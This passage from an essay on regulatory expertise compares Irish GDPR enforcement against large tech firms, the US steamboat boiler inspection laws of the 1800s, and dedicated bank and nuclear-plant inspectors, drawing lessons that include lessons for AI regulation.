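Ireland also has a financial interest in these companies. Meta's Irish unit had a corporation tax charge of €478 million last year (The Irish Times, *Meta’s Irish arm sets aside €4bn to deal with data breach fines*, 2026), more than sixteen times the regulator's budget. In October 2025 the government appointed Niamh Sweeney, a former Facebook lobbyist, as one of the regulator's three commissioners, and privacy campaigners objected. These facts help explain why other authorities have distrusted Irish leniency, though they don't prove regulatory capture.

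### How Meta kept its advertisements

Those suspicions became an open dispute in a case that began on the day the GDPR took effect. NOYB, a campaign group founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, complained that Facebook and Instagram had forced people to accept personalised advertising by writing it into the terms of service. Meta argued that the advertising was part of its contract with each user and so needed no separate consent.

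The Irish regulator opened its inquiry in August 2018 and circulated draft decisions in October 2021. It accepted that a contract could justify the advertising, and proposed to fine Facebook between €28 million and €36 million for explaining the arrangement badly. It consulted 47 other authorities, and ten objected. In December 2022 the European board rejected the contract argument and ordered higher fines. On 31 December the Irish regulator fined Meta €210 million over Facebook, almost six times the maximum it had first proposed, and €180 million over Instagram. It gave the company three months to comply.

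Meta appealed and, in April 2023, changed its legal argument, claiming a "legitimate interest" in showing personalised advertisements unless a user objected. The EU's highest court undermined that argument in July, in a German case. Norway's data-protection authority then used an emergency power to ban the practice there, and in October the European Data Protection Board extended the ban across Europe. In November Meta began asking users to choose between consenting to tracking and paying at least €9.99 a month. A year later it cut the price and added a free version with less personalised advertising.

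European users therefore got a choice they had not had in 2018, but only after more than five years and intervention by a court, the board and a Norwegian regulator. Users who clicked "accept" still got personalised advertising. The later stages were also partly due to the Digital Markets Act, under which the European Commission fined Meta in 2025.

The board had also told the Irish regulator to investigate whether Meta used especially sensitive data, such as information about health or religion. The regulator sued the board for exceeding its authority. In January 2025 the EU's General Court ruled that the board can order a lead authority to widen an investigation. Other regulators therefore have a remedy when a lead authority investigates too narrowly, but the court case took about two years.

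### Billions in fines, millions in payments

Companies do not have to pay Irish data-protection fines until a court confirms them, and an appeal delays confirmation. By September 2026 Ireland's regulator had imposed about €4.5 billion in fines and companies had paid barely €20 million, less than 0.5%, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). Each of Meta's two advertising fines is larger than the total collected, so Meta cannot have paid either in full.

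In 2025 Ireland's Data Protection Commission imposed €530.8 million in fines and collected €125,000. The €125,000 came from a Dublin public education body that admitted fault, apologised and did not contest the fine in court. According to MLex's *Watchdogs issued €1.15bn in fines in 2025*, national authorities across Europe issued €1.15 billion in fines that year, so Ireland accounted for nearly half.

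The table shows how long some of the largest cases took, from the complaint or the start of the inquiry to the decision.

| Case | Opened | Decision | Time | Fine | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, targeted advertising (Luxembourg) | May 2018 | July 2021 | 3 years 2 months | €746 million | Court annulled the fine in March 2026 |
| Meta, basis for advertising (Ireland) | May 2018 | December 2022 | 4 years 7 months | €390 million | Meta appealed |
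| LinkedIn, targeted advertising (Ireland) | May 2018 | October 2024 | 6 years 5 months | €310 million | LinkedIn appealed |
| TikTok, transfers to China (Ireland) | September 2021 | April 2025 | 3 years 7 months | €530 million | Court upheld the fine in June 2026 |
| Google, location data (Ireland) | February 2020 | September 2026 | 6 years 7 months | €403 million | Google has six months to comply |
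| Meta, phone photo galleries (Italy) | July 2025 | November 2026 | 1 year 4 months | €805 million | Meta can halve the fine by complying |

A long inquiry can continue after the conduct it examines has ended. The Google decision covers how three location features worked between May 2018 and 4 February 2020, according to the Data Protection Commission (2026). Google had since announced that it would store people's location timelines on their phones instead of its servers. Associated Press' *Google fined €403 million by EU over location data privacy violations* (2026) reports that the regulator has three more inquiries into Google open.

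Delay also makes a fine cheaper. If the fine accrues no interest, a company that earns 8 percent a year on its money needs to set aside only about €58 million today to pay €100 million in seven years. An unpaid fine can still matter, though. Meta's Irish arm has set aside €4 billion for data-protection fines, so it evidently expects to pay a large sum eventually.

Italy's authority moved faster partly because it did not have to wait for Ireland. It used a national law on access to information stored on a person's device, which falls outside the GDPR's lead-authority rule. Xinhua's *Italy fines Meta 805 mln euros over access to Android users' data* (2026) reports that the authority did a technical analysis of Facebook's Android app after a consumer group complained. The authority found that a feature suggesting pictures to post was reading people's galleries without valid consent. Meta has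 60 days to switch the feature off by default and ask for consent separately. An investigator can check much of this on an ordinary phone, and the discount gives Meta a reason to comply now rather than spend years in court.

### Changes before launch

Regulators have often got quicker results by questioning a product before its release. In February 2020, Irish officials inspected Facebook's Dublin office days before the planned European launch of its dating service, because they had received no assessment of the privacy risks. Facebook postponed the launch until October. In June 2024, Meta agreed to the Irish regulator's request to stop preparing to train AI models on Europeans' public posts. It went ahead in 2025 after giving people more notice, a simpler objection form and a way to make all their old posts private at once. X had already begun using Europeans' posts to train its Grok models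 when the regulator went to the High Court in August 2024. Within days, X agreed to suspend the practice.

LinkedIn told the Commission in March 2025 that it would start training AI models on members' data that November. After the regulator objected, LinkedIn used less data from a shorter period, strengthened the safeguards that keep out under-18s, and filtered out some sensitive material, such as trade union content. OpenAI showed Irish officials how its ChatGPT Agent worked before launching it in Europe in July 2025, but most of the changes that followed were clearer notices and warnings.

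A company that wants to launch on a particular date has a reason to answer the regulator's questions quickly, whereas a company appealing a fine benefits from delay. The regulator still has less power than it would under pre-market approval, because a company does not need its permission to launch. It can advise, investigate or go to court, and the Commission stresses that it has not approved Meta's or LinkedIn's AI training.

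Some of the oldest problems have also persisted. In 2024 the Commission examined how outside developers access Meta's user data, the route Kogan had used a decade earlier, and was concerned about whether Meta could properly identify the developers. Meta has since extended its identity checks to all outside developers and cuts off those who don't complete an annual review.

### Less tracking, fewer small companies

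The economists Guy Aridor, Yeon-Koo Che and Tobias Salz used data from a company that observed visitors to many travel websites to study the GDPR's effect on tracking. The number of consumers the company could observe fell by about 12 percent after the law took effect, but it could follow the remaining ones for longer. Some of those who disappeared had probably protected their privacy in other ways before, such as by deleting cookies, so part of the decline may be people switching from one method to another.

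Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg examined more than 27,000 websites and found that the sites used 15 percent fewer outside technology suppliers for European visitors a week after the EU's data-protection law took effect. The websites were more likely to drop small suppliers, so the relative shares of Google and Facebook grew. Most of the overall change had faded by the end of 2018, but some persisted in advertising, which regulators watched most closely.

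Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler and colleagues estimated that the GDPR drove about a third of apps out of Google's app store and halved the entry of new ones. Many of the apps that left had few users, so the loss of new apps probably did more harm. Small developers have to understand the same law as Google with far fewer lawyers.

Apple reduced tracking more abruptly than European regulators did. In April 2021 it began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites, and Meta expected the change to cost it about $10 billion in 2022. Apple could block much of the tracking automatically because the data had to pass through software it controlled. Regulators later questioned whether the rules favoured Apple's own advertising business.

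### When the company cannot find the data

This enforcement assumes that a company can explain what it does with data. In a 2021 memo that the news site Motherboard published the following year, Facebook engineers warned that the company lacked adequate control over how its advertising systems used data. They compared the problem to pouring ink into a lake and trying to get it back into the bottle. They doubted Facebook could safely promise regulators not to use a given type of data for a given purpose. Meta replied that the memo left out its extensive controls and did not show that it was breaking the law. But in 2022, when a court-appointed expert asked two Facebook engineers where the company kept all the data about a single user, they said no one person could answer.

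In 2018 a user asked Facebook for information from databases that its download tools did not reach, and Facebook refused. The Irish regulator produced a preliminary draft decision in October 2025, which Meta went to court to challenge. In a separate case, the regulator fined Tinder's operator €11 million because tens of thousands of users had received copies of their data with categories missing or only summarised (Rijo, 2026, *Ireland's DPC fines Tinder operator €11m over incomplete data downloads*). The operator plans to appeal.

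TikTok gave investigators a wrong answer about where its data was. During the Irish inquiry into transfers to China, it said that staff there could view Europeans' data remotely but that no servers in China stored it. In February 2025 TikTok discovered that some servers there did store such data, and it told the regulator in April, the month of the decision. The regulator fined TikTok over the remote access and had to open a second inquiry into the storage, which included an inspection of TikTok's offices in November. Asking TikTok more questions about storage would not have helped until it checked its own servers, whether it had been careless or just mistaken.

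### Does careful procedure pay off?

Irish regulators have long answered complaints about their slowness by saying that a decision is worthless if a company can overturn it on appeal. TikTok's case supports their argument. *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok's China data-transfer ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the High Court upheld both the finding that TikTok had broken the law and the full €530 million fine, but told the regulator to reconsider the order suspending the transfers. TikTok had said that complying would mean relocating thousands of staff and spending billions of dollars. The transfers could continue throughout the appeal because the court had already frozen the order.

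An appeal court annulled Luxembourg's record fine against Amazon in March 2026 because the regulator had not properly carried out its analysis (Reuters, *Win for Amazon as Luxembourg court scraps record $854 million privacy fine*, 2026). In particular, the regulator had not assessed whether Amazon's breaches were deliberate or negligent (Newman, *Amazon GDPR fine scrapped as Luxembourg watchdog told to reassess case*, 2026). The EU's highest court made clear that a GDPR fine requires such a finding only in December 2023, more than two years after Luxembourg's decision, so the annulment does not necessarily show that the regulator should have taken more care. The regulator, the CNPD (2026), says that the court confirmed its key findings and that Amazon now complies. If so, the case changed Amazon's conduct without Amazon having to pay the fine.

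Care does not explain all of the delay either. LinkedIn's appeal against its €310 million fine had to wait while the High Court considered what kind of appeal the law allowed and whether companies could introduce new evidence. The court heard three days of argument on these questions in December 2025, more than seven years after the GDPR took effect. Meta had asked the courts to pause one of its appeals until a different case ended in Luxembourg. The High Court agreed, and the regulator had to appeal that decision to get the case moving again.

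The EU has set deadlines for regulators. Under procedural rules adopted in November 2025, a lead authority will normally have 15 months to investigate a cross-border case, with up to 12 more for a complex one. The Irish regulator took more than 40 months to produce a first draft of its decision on Meta's advertising. The new rules, which apply from April 2027, also give companies and complainants clearer rights to be heard and let authorities settle simple complaints early.

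In the same month the European Commission proposed loosening the GDPR. Its plan would narrow the definition of personal data, make it easier to train AI models on such data and require companies to report fewer breaches. An earlier proposal would excuse more small and medium-sized companies from keeping detailed records. In March 2026 legislators were still debating changes to the consent rules for targeted advertising.

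The new deadlines do not bind the courts. Amazon filed its appeal on 29 October 2021 and did not get a first hearing until January 2024, according to PPC Land's *Luxembourg court annuls Amazon's €746m GDPR fine, sends case back to regulator*. The appeal, which Amazon won, lasted longer than the investigation.

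## How can a state build expertise it lacks?

Ireland's data-protection regulator added about 100 people in three years, and it could recruit from established professions. The US Congress had no such professions to draw on in the 1830s, when it tried to stop steamboats from exploding. Few Americans understood steam boilers, and most of those who did worked in the industry. Congress needed two laws and fourteen years to create a competent body of inspectors.

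### Experiments the industry had not done

In 1830 a boiler explosion on the *Helen McGregor* killed about 60 people near Memphis, and the House of Representatives asked the Treasury to investigate. Steamboat owners and captains were reluctant to help. The Treasury instead paid for experiments at the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society that promoted applied science. The Institute proposed a budget of $1,500. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) says the Treasury's funding is considered the first federal grant for scientific research.

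Between 1831 and 1836 a team under Alexander Dallas Bache, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, tested the popular explanations for boiler explosions, at times by blowing up boilers in a quarry. The team disproved the theory that water in a hot boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen and the hydrogen exploded. They also found that the more water they injected into an overheated boiler, the further the pressure fell, which contradicted the theory that the water flashed into steam and burst the boiler. Finally, they showed that a boiler could explode without any sudden rise in pressure. This suggested that the cause was weak metal, which an inspector could look for in advance.

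Bache's report came with a draft law that would have set a minimum thickness for boiler plates and required every boiler to be tested at three times its working pressure. Congress used almost none of the draft in 1838. Few people on the rivers read the report, since the Institute printed only 500 copies outside its own journal. Engineers knew that explosions often followed low water, but not why. The pumps that fed the boilers ran off the main shaft and stopped whenever the boat did, so at a dock the water level fell and the fires weakened the exposed metal.

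### A law without qualified inspectors

On 25 April 1838, all four boilers of the *Moselle* exploded as it left Cincinnati, killing about 150 people. Congress passed its first steamboat safety law that July. The law required owners to get a certificate from an inspector appointed by a federal judge, and the inspector could have no financial interest in making engines or boilers. The judges were not experts themselves, and Lindsey (2026) points out in *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* that they had few qualified candidates because people who understood steamboats had every reason to invest in building them.

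The Act required inspectors to certify that boilers were fit for use but did not define fitness. Owners paid inspectors $5 for each certificate, and those whose boats called at several ports could choose the most lenient inspector. In 1848 the Commissioner of Patents reported to the Senate that hardly anyone in the country was competent to judge both a hull and a boiler. Prosecutors had brought only 18 cases in ten years.

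The Act's few precise rules did no better. One required owners to replace the hemp ropes in their steering gear with iron rods or chains, which made the boats so hard to handle that Congress dropped the rule in 1843. Another required engineers to open the safety valve whenever a boat stopped, which could apparently cause an explosion in some conditions.

### The inspectors of 1852

On 28 July 1852 the *Henry Clay* burned on the Hudson after racing a rival, and at least 70 people died. Congress passed a new Act 33 days later, but a Senate committee had recommended many of its technical rules in 1840, and most of those dated back to Bache's draft of 1836. Lindsey, who calls the disaster an explosion, says Congress acted in great haste, which is true of the vote but not of those rules.

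The US Congress split the steamboat inspector's job in two. Each of 25 customs districts got an inspector of hulls, who had to know shipbuilding, and an inspector of boilers, who had to know the work of a ship's engineer. Nine supervising inspectors oversaw them and heard appeals, bringing the total to 59. The government paid them fixed salaries and kept the fees, so an inspector no longer lost income by refusing a certificate. In 1856 they inspected 1,122 steamers and licensed more than 2,500 pilots and nearly 3,000 engineers.

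Inspectors needed little theory to run the main boiler test. An inspector filled the boiler with cold water and raised the pressure to one and a half times the limit he would allow in service. A new high-pressure boiler of standard size, made of quarter-inch iron, could run at 110 pounds per square inch if it held at 165. Water barely expands when a plate gives way, so a boiler that failed the test leaked instead of exploding.

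The supervising inspectors also met as a national board. The Senate confirmed the first seven on 4 September 1852, and by 1 January, when the Act took effect, they had already written rules on inspections, passenger numbers and signals in fog.

The board got its knowledge by hiring people from the industry, as the Bureau of Corporations later did with railway clerks. Its first president was a steamboat captain who had inspected hulls for insurers. The supervising inspector for Boston was apparently a pilot who had been acquitted of manslaughter after 15 passengers drowned during a race. The board resisted pressure several times, though such men might have gone easy on old colleagues. When engineers in Cincinnati proposed that their society's examinations should decide who got a licence, the board replied that inspectors could not delegate that judgment. It also rejected a safety device whose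 inventor had influential friends at the Treasury.

The steamboat pilots had more success. Mark Twain, a former pilot, wrote that a new pilot needed the signatures of two licensed pilots, so once all the licensed pilots had joined one association, it could keep anyone else out of the trade.

Politicians also threatened the board's expertise. Soon after a new president took office in March 1853, an engineer complained in Scientific American's *The New Steamboat Law* that the government had replaced some of the best supervising inspectors with men who knew nothing of the business. In two districts, he had heard, neither supervising inspector could "stop the engines to save their lives". The magazine itself, in *Steamboat Inspectors*, considered the inspectors in its own district too lenient. People also disagreed about who counted as an expert. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt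 2008) traces the controversy over Evans's patent safety guard, which the Treasury introduced, and treats it as a failure of scientific technology.

### Did the boats become safer?

The board reported that accidents on the western rivers killed 1,571 people in the five years before the Act and 315 in the five years after. The first figure came from newspapers, which exaggerated deaths. In the late 1850s they counted nearly twice as many as the inspectors did. Even if the first figure was twice the true number, deaths fell by more than half while traffic grew.

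Langlois and colleagues have better data because they checked the newspapers against shipping directories and allowed for how far people travelled. The table totals their yearly figures for boiler explosions on the western rivers. A person-mile is one passenger or crew member travelling one mile.

| Years | Explosions | Deaths | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
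|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1829–36 | 49 | 448 | 24 | 217 |
| 1837–44 | 74 | 777 | 12 | 130 |
| 1845–52 | 103 | 1,191 | 9 | 99 |
| 1853–60 | 47 | 578 | 2 | 28 |

Steamboat travel was getting safer long before Congress had competent inspectors. Boilermakers and engineers kept making small improvements, and around 1850 many boats installed a separate pump that kept feeding the boilers at the dock. The 1838 Act had no measurable effect on the trend, but the 1852 Act did. Estimates by Langlois and colleagues imply that there would have been about 131 explosions between 1853 and 1860 if the earlier trend had continued, compared with the 47 that happened. The gap was widest in 1853, with 22 expected explosions and 5 actual ones, and had narrowed to 10 expected and 6 actual by 1860. The Act seems to have brought forward much of an improvement that was already coming.

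In 1966 the historian John G. Burke argued instead that an unregulated industry was failing until scientists and an angry public pushed Congress into regulating it. The figures support his view that the 1852 Act was valuable, but not that the industry was failing. Langlois and colleagues suggest that federal research may have mattered more than the rules, which is plausible but hard to test. The Commissioner of Patents made Bache's work available to many more people by reprinting long extracts in an 1849 report, of which the government printed 10,000 copies. Langlois and colleagues looked for a sudden change in 1850, soon after that report, and found no significant one, but such a test would not detect the effect of knowledge that spread gradually.

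### Rules that nobody enforced

On 27 April 1865 the *Sultana* exploded near Memphis, killing more than 1,700 people, most of them Union soldiers returning from Confederate prison camps. The boat had a badly patched boiler and carried more than 2,400 people, far more than it was built for. Lindsey blames corruption and scattered enforcement, and argues that the 1852 Act lacked a central regulator. But the supervising inspectors had been making national rules for twelve years, including rules on passenger numbers. The state already knew that overloading and bad boilers were dangerous, so more expertise would not have made anyone stop the boat.

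Congress reorganised the service in 1871. Under *Title 52 Steam Vessels*, the part of federal law that covered it, a supervising inspector-general ran the service on $3,500 a year, and his duties included making its administration ["correct and uniform"]. Lindsey says steamboat safety needed no massive reform after that. In 1904, however, the *General Slocum* burned in New York, killing about 1,000 people. The official papers on the disaster, published by the U.S. Coast Guard, record that prosecutors put two assistant inspectors on trial and that the investigating commission also found fault with their superiors.

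### Were the early laws too vague?

Lindsey uses this history to criticise S.B. 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the largest AI models assess and limit the risk of catastrophe. The governor vetoed it in September 2024. The bill left many technical details to a state agency and a new board. Lindsey compares this to the vagueness of the 1838 Act, and wants legislators to use technical advice to write detailed rules and a central regulator to enforce them.

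The 1852 Act, which also left much to a board, is a better comparison. The board's supervising inspectors filled gaps in the law within weeks and kept revising their rules, while Congress ignored their proposed amendments throughout the 1850s. In 1838 Congress had left the details to individual inspectors who might know nothing about boilers and had no superior to correct their mistakes.

Lindsey's evidence also shows how quickly precise rules can go out of date. S.B. 1047 covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train and cost over $100 million. From 2027, the agency could have changed the computing threshold but not the cost threshold. Policy analysts had projected that the cost of such a training run would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029, so a model could have become exempt just because computing got cheaper. This supports Lindsey's other recommendation,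 that regulators should be able to adapt the rules.

### Hiring, borrowing and testing today

The steamboat board complained in its first year that some inspectors' pay was too low to keep competent people. Regulators still have this problem. More than 1,000 people, about a third of the staff, left the US Securities and Exchange Commission between 1998 and 2000. In 2002 Congress let the agency pay more than the normal civil-service scale, as bank regulators already could. Higher pay can work as soon as a legislature votes for it, and it gives officials less reason to count on a later job in industry. It cannot fully close the gap where companies pay far more than any government would.

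A state can also make the industry pay for its regulators. In 1992 Congress let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve new medicines before companies can sell them, charge for its reviews. The fees were meant to raise about $330 million over five years and pay for about 600 more reviewers. Reviews became faster. These fees are safer in one respect than the $5 that steamboat owners paid, because a drug company cannot take its money to a more lenient agency. But Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates its review deadlines with the companies. Von Knebel's *Bridging the Expertise Gap* links the fees to more withdrawals of unsafe drugs after approval. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, although FDA officials disputed their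 data.

Secondments, in which a company's employees work for the government temporarily, can supply experts within months. Canada plans to bring 50 outside leaders into its public service this way. The government loses secondees' knowledge when they leave, unless permanent staff have learned from them, and secondees may favour an employer they expect to return to. The evidence on that risk is mixed. Von Knebel cites studies in which companies preferred to hire regulators who had been tougher than average, but also evidence that commissioners who later joined the industry became friendlier to it in their last year in office. Barring people from industry jobs for a time after they leave government would reduce the temptation, but might put off good applicants.

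Some competition authorities have built permanent teams of data scientists. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority started one in 2018, and by 2020 it could compare a week of search queries from Google and Microsoft's Bing to see how much more data Google had. Such a team still needs the legal power to demand data from companies, but it can draw its own conclusions instead of accepting the companies' analysis.

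A state laboratory gives a regulator the most independence, because the regulator can produce its own evidence. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), for example, has tested cars at its own laboratory in Michigan since the early 1970s. But this approach is slow. Bache's experiments took five years, and Congress took another sixteen to use most of the results. A laboratory also needs access to the product. Bache's team could obtain boilers and blow them up, and the EPA can borrow cars from their owners, but a government body that wants to test an unreleased AI model has to ask the developer for access or compel the developer to provide it.

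## Do dedicated inspectors close the gap?

The steamboat inspectors of 1852 saw each boat about once a year, and a boiler plate rarely changed much between visits. But a bank can take on new risks within days and lose its depositors within hours, so American regulators use dedicated inspectors, who work continuously on one company or site, whether or not they have offices there. The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, has teams for the largest banks, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has inspectors at every nuclear power plant.

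Dedicated inspectors practise supervision, which means they may demand unpublished information from a company and decide how to act on it. The Board of Control had both powers over the East India Company, but it worked from letters that were months old, whereas a bank's supervisors can ask a manager about a decision the day after it is made.

### A year with a large bank

*Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues, 2017) describes how the Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervised large financial firms in 2014. It oversaw about a dozen of the firms whose failure would do the most damage to the financial system. Each firm had its own team of 8 to 21 supervisors, 12 on average, plus an average of nine specialists in particular risks, such as running short of cash. A typical firm therefore had about 20 supervisors, while JPMorgan Chase, one of these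 firms, had more than 240,000 employees.

Twenty people cannot recheck the work of 240,000. The Fed itself assesses a bank's financial strength, but otherwise its supervisors mainly judge whether the bank has sound ways of finding and controlling its own risks.

The head of the team starts the year with a list of the firm's main risks and a plan of work, which the firm does not see. The team then spends most of its time on routine monitoring. The firm sends daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports, including those its own executives and directors use, and the team can ask for any other data. Nobody could study all of this in detail, so supervisors mostly look for changes. They also meet people from the chief executive down to the heads of individual businesses. They might ask, "How did you get comfortable with that decision?" They often ask several people the same question because conflicting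 answers can reveal a problem.

If something looks wrong, the team can investigate informally or open a targeted examination. In an examination, the Fed notifies the bank and requests information, sets out its questions in a memo, tests the bank's practices, presents the results at a meeting and sends a formal report. Supervisors often prefer the informal route because it is quicker. Other reviews compare many banks at once. In 2016 the annual review of capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses, covered 33 firms. If the Fed objected to a firm's capital plan, it could restrict the firm's dividends. Each year, the team also proposes a rating for its firm from 1 (best) to 5, and a committee of senior Fed officials decides the final rating.

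When supervisors find a deficiency, they usually write to the bank's directors and set a deadline for fixing it. The table lists their main measures, from mildest to most severe, and how many of each the New York Fed's large firms received between January 2011 and November 2014.

| Measure | What it does | Number | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matter requiring attention | Tells the bank to fix a problem within a reasonable time | 1,340 | No |
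| Matter requiring immediate attention | Tells the bank to fix a more serious problem at once | 160 | No |
| Memorandum of understanding or similar agreement | Usually covers several problems and may restrict the bank until it fixes them | 20 | No |
| Formal action, such as a cease-and-desist order | Has legal force, with fines or limits on growth if the bank disobeys | 20 | Usually |

Outsiders could therefore see little more than 1 percent of these measures. Banks were also slow to comply. They took an average of 1.4 years to resolve the ordinary "matters requiring attention" closed by November 2014, and another 660 were still open after an average of 1.7 years. Supervisors can skip the milder measures when a problem is serious enough.

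### Inspectors at the reactor

The NRC began stationing resident inspectors at nuclear plants in the late 1970s and expanded the programme after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Most sites have at least two, who have offices at the plant and can enter most of it unannounced. On a normal day they visit the control room, attend the operators' meetings, read the plant's reports of new faults and watch some of the tests and repairs. Specialists from the NRC's regional offices visit to inspect areas such as radiation protection.

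Being on site matters more at a reactor than at a bank, because an inspector at a reactor can see a leak or hear a failing pump. The New York Fed's teams used to have offices inside the banks and spent about 90 percent of their hours there. By 2014 that share had fallen to 55 percent. The New York Fed was moving the teams back to its own building, since they could now read the banks' systems remotely and might be more independent at a distance.

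The NRC also publishes most of its findings and grades them by colour, from green to red. Bank supervisors keep most of theirs confidential, partly because bad news can start a run on a bank.

### Does more attention make banks safer?

Comparing closely supervised banks with others would be misleading, because supervisors spend more time on risky banks. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016) avoids this problem by using the Fed's twelve districts, whose boundaries date from its founding in 1913. Supervisors in each district give extra attention to its largest banks. At the end of 2014, the largest bank in the New York district had $2.6 trillion in assets, and the largest in the St Louis district had $26 billion. A $20 billion bank would rank near the top in St Louis but far down the list in New York.

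Hirtle and colleagues matched banks that ranked in roughly the top five of their district with similar banks elsewhere that did not. According to Fed time records from 2006 to 2014, the top-ranked banks received more than twice the supervisory hours that their size, complexity and condition would predict. The share of their loans that had gone bad was 15 to 25 percent lower than at the matched banks, and their earnings were steadier, especially in downturns. The researchers estimate that 20 percent more supervisory time is associated with 9 to 10 percent lower earnings volatility. The top-ranked banks were no less profitable and did not grow significantly more slowly.

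The study does not show what supervisors did to achieve this, and the matching may have missed some differences between the banks, such as how much competition they faced. The study also leaves out the very largest banks because no other district has a similar bank. It is therefore good evidence for closer supervision of medium-sized and fairly large banks, but it does not test the teams facing the widest capability gap.

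The effect of supervision also depends on who does it. Since the mid-1990s federal and state examiners have taken turns at many state-chartered banks, usually every 12 or 18 months. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, used this rotation to compare how the two groups rated the same banks. In simplified form, they estimated:

rating = bank's usual rating + effect of the date + *β* × federal examiner + error

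"Federal examiner" is 1 when a federal agency examines the bank and 0 when the state does, so *β* measures the difference between federal and state ratings. *β* was positive, and a higher rating is worse, so federal examiners were harsher. Federal examiners made 62 percent of all downgrades between 1996 and 2010. The two groups differed most in their scores for management, which depend heavily on an examiner's judgment.

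State leniency seems to have done harm. States whose examiners were more lenient relative to federal examiners had more bank failures, and banks that the two rated very differently were more likely to fail later. Under federal examiners, banks reported more capital and more bad loans, but their lending grew just as fast. State examiners were more lenient where unemployment was high, which suggests that they were trying to protect the local economy. They were also more lenient where their agencies had less money and fewer skilled staff. The banks were mostly small and had started with good ratings, so the effect may differ in size for Wall Street banks.

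### Silicon Valley Bank and Davis-Besse

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups, tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and put much of its new money into long-term bonds. When interest rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value. The bank's published accounts showed that by the end of that year it had about $15 billion of unrealised losses on bonds it planned to hold until they matured, almost as much as its shareholders' equity. On 9 March 2023 depositors withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

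Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed in March 2023, about three times the average for similar banks, according to the Fed's own review that April. In 2021 supervisors criticised how the bank tested its ability to survive a sudden loss of deposits. In 2022 they found its board's oversight and risk management deficient. They then spent more than seven months preparing a memorandum of understanding, and the bank failed before they delivered it.

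The Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure, led by Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, found that supervisors had underestimated how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew. It attributed the supervisory failures partly to looser rules and to pressure on staff to gather more evidence before acting. A firm deadline would have helped more than better information, because supervisors already had most of the facts they needed.

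At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, inspectors missed more of the problem. In March 2002, workers repairing the reactor found that acid from leaking cooling water had eaten a hole through more than six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining still held back the high-pressure cooling water.

Resident inspectors had worked at Davis-Besse while the hole was growing. They knew that rust kept clogging some filters and that workers repeatedly had to clean acid deposits off the air coolers, but they did not realise that these were signs of damage to the lid. The company had photographs from 2000 showing rust-coloured deposits running down the lid, but it gave the NRC misleading accounts of its past inspections. In 2006 it agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution over those accounts.

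The NRC also had a chance to act sooner. After operators of other plants found cracks in similar reactor lids in 2001, the NRC asked for inspections by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's operator wanted to wait for the plant's planned shutdown at the end of the following March. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down but then agreed to let it run until mid-February. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the staff had agreed largely out of concern about the company's costs, but the NRC's chairman disputed this conclusion.

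Training inspectors to recognise the signs of corrosion could have helped with the first failure at Davis-Besse. It would have done little about the second failure there, or about the delayed memorandum at Silicon Valley Bank, because in both cases officials had identified a risk but hesitated to impose the cost of dealing with it.

### Keeping inspectors independent

Dedicated inspectors are especially at risk of regulatory capture because they work with the same people for years and outsiders see few of their decisions. In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, reviewed how the New York Fed had supervised banks before the financial crisis. His confidential report, later made public, described supervisors who deferred to the banks and were afraid to speak up within the Fed.

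Rotation is a common safeguard. The Fed normally moves supervisors to another firm after at most five years, and the NRC has used a seven-year limit for resident inspectors. But the heads of the New York Fed's teams stayed only 2.3 years on average, according to Eisenbach and colleagues. Many findings took more than a year to resolve, so the person who issued one might leave before the bank had complied. Rotation brings in people with a new perspective, but it loses some of the detailed knowledge that justifies a dedicated team.

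There is better evidence on using a second team. Banks used to face both federal and state examiners in each period. Agarwal and colleagues found that supervision became significantly more lenient once the two began alternating. State examiners also raised ratings more often, which undid some of the federal downgrades. A second team therefore seems to work better alongside the first than in alternation with it.

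A second team also needs the power to act. Washington Mutual, a $300 billion savings bank, failed in 2008 after its main regulator and the federal deposit insurer disagreed about how to treat it. A congressional investigation blamed the failure largely on the resulting delay.

Since the mid-2000s, US law has also required a cooling-off period for senior bank examiners, who must wait a year after leaving the government before joining a bank they oversaw. Agarwal and colleagues found no evidence that state examiners were lenient because they wanted jobs at banks. This weakens the case for long bans on ordinary examiners, but it is limited evidence about senior officials who oversee the largest banks, because they have more to gain.

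Publishing findings lets outsiders notice when a regulator does nothing, but it only helps if the findings are right. The NRC publicly rated Davis-Besse well until workers found the hole. Publishing Silicon Valley Bank's 31 findings might have forced the Fed to act earlier, or it might just have started the run earlier. A regulator could reduce that danger by delaying publication, but then the findings would mainly help people judge the supervisors afterwards.

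### The Fed pulls back

Michelle Bowman, who succeeded Barr as vice chair for supervision in 2025, thinks supervisors have spent too much time on paperwork. In new principles sent to staff that October, the Fed told examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and avoid "excessive attention to processes, procedures, and documentation", Fortune (2025) reported. It also told them to rely first on the work of other state and federal supervisors, and to examine a bank themselves only if that is impossible, according to American Banker's *Fed memo previews big changes to bank oversight*.

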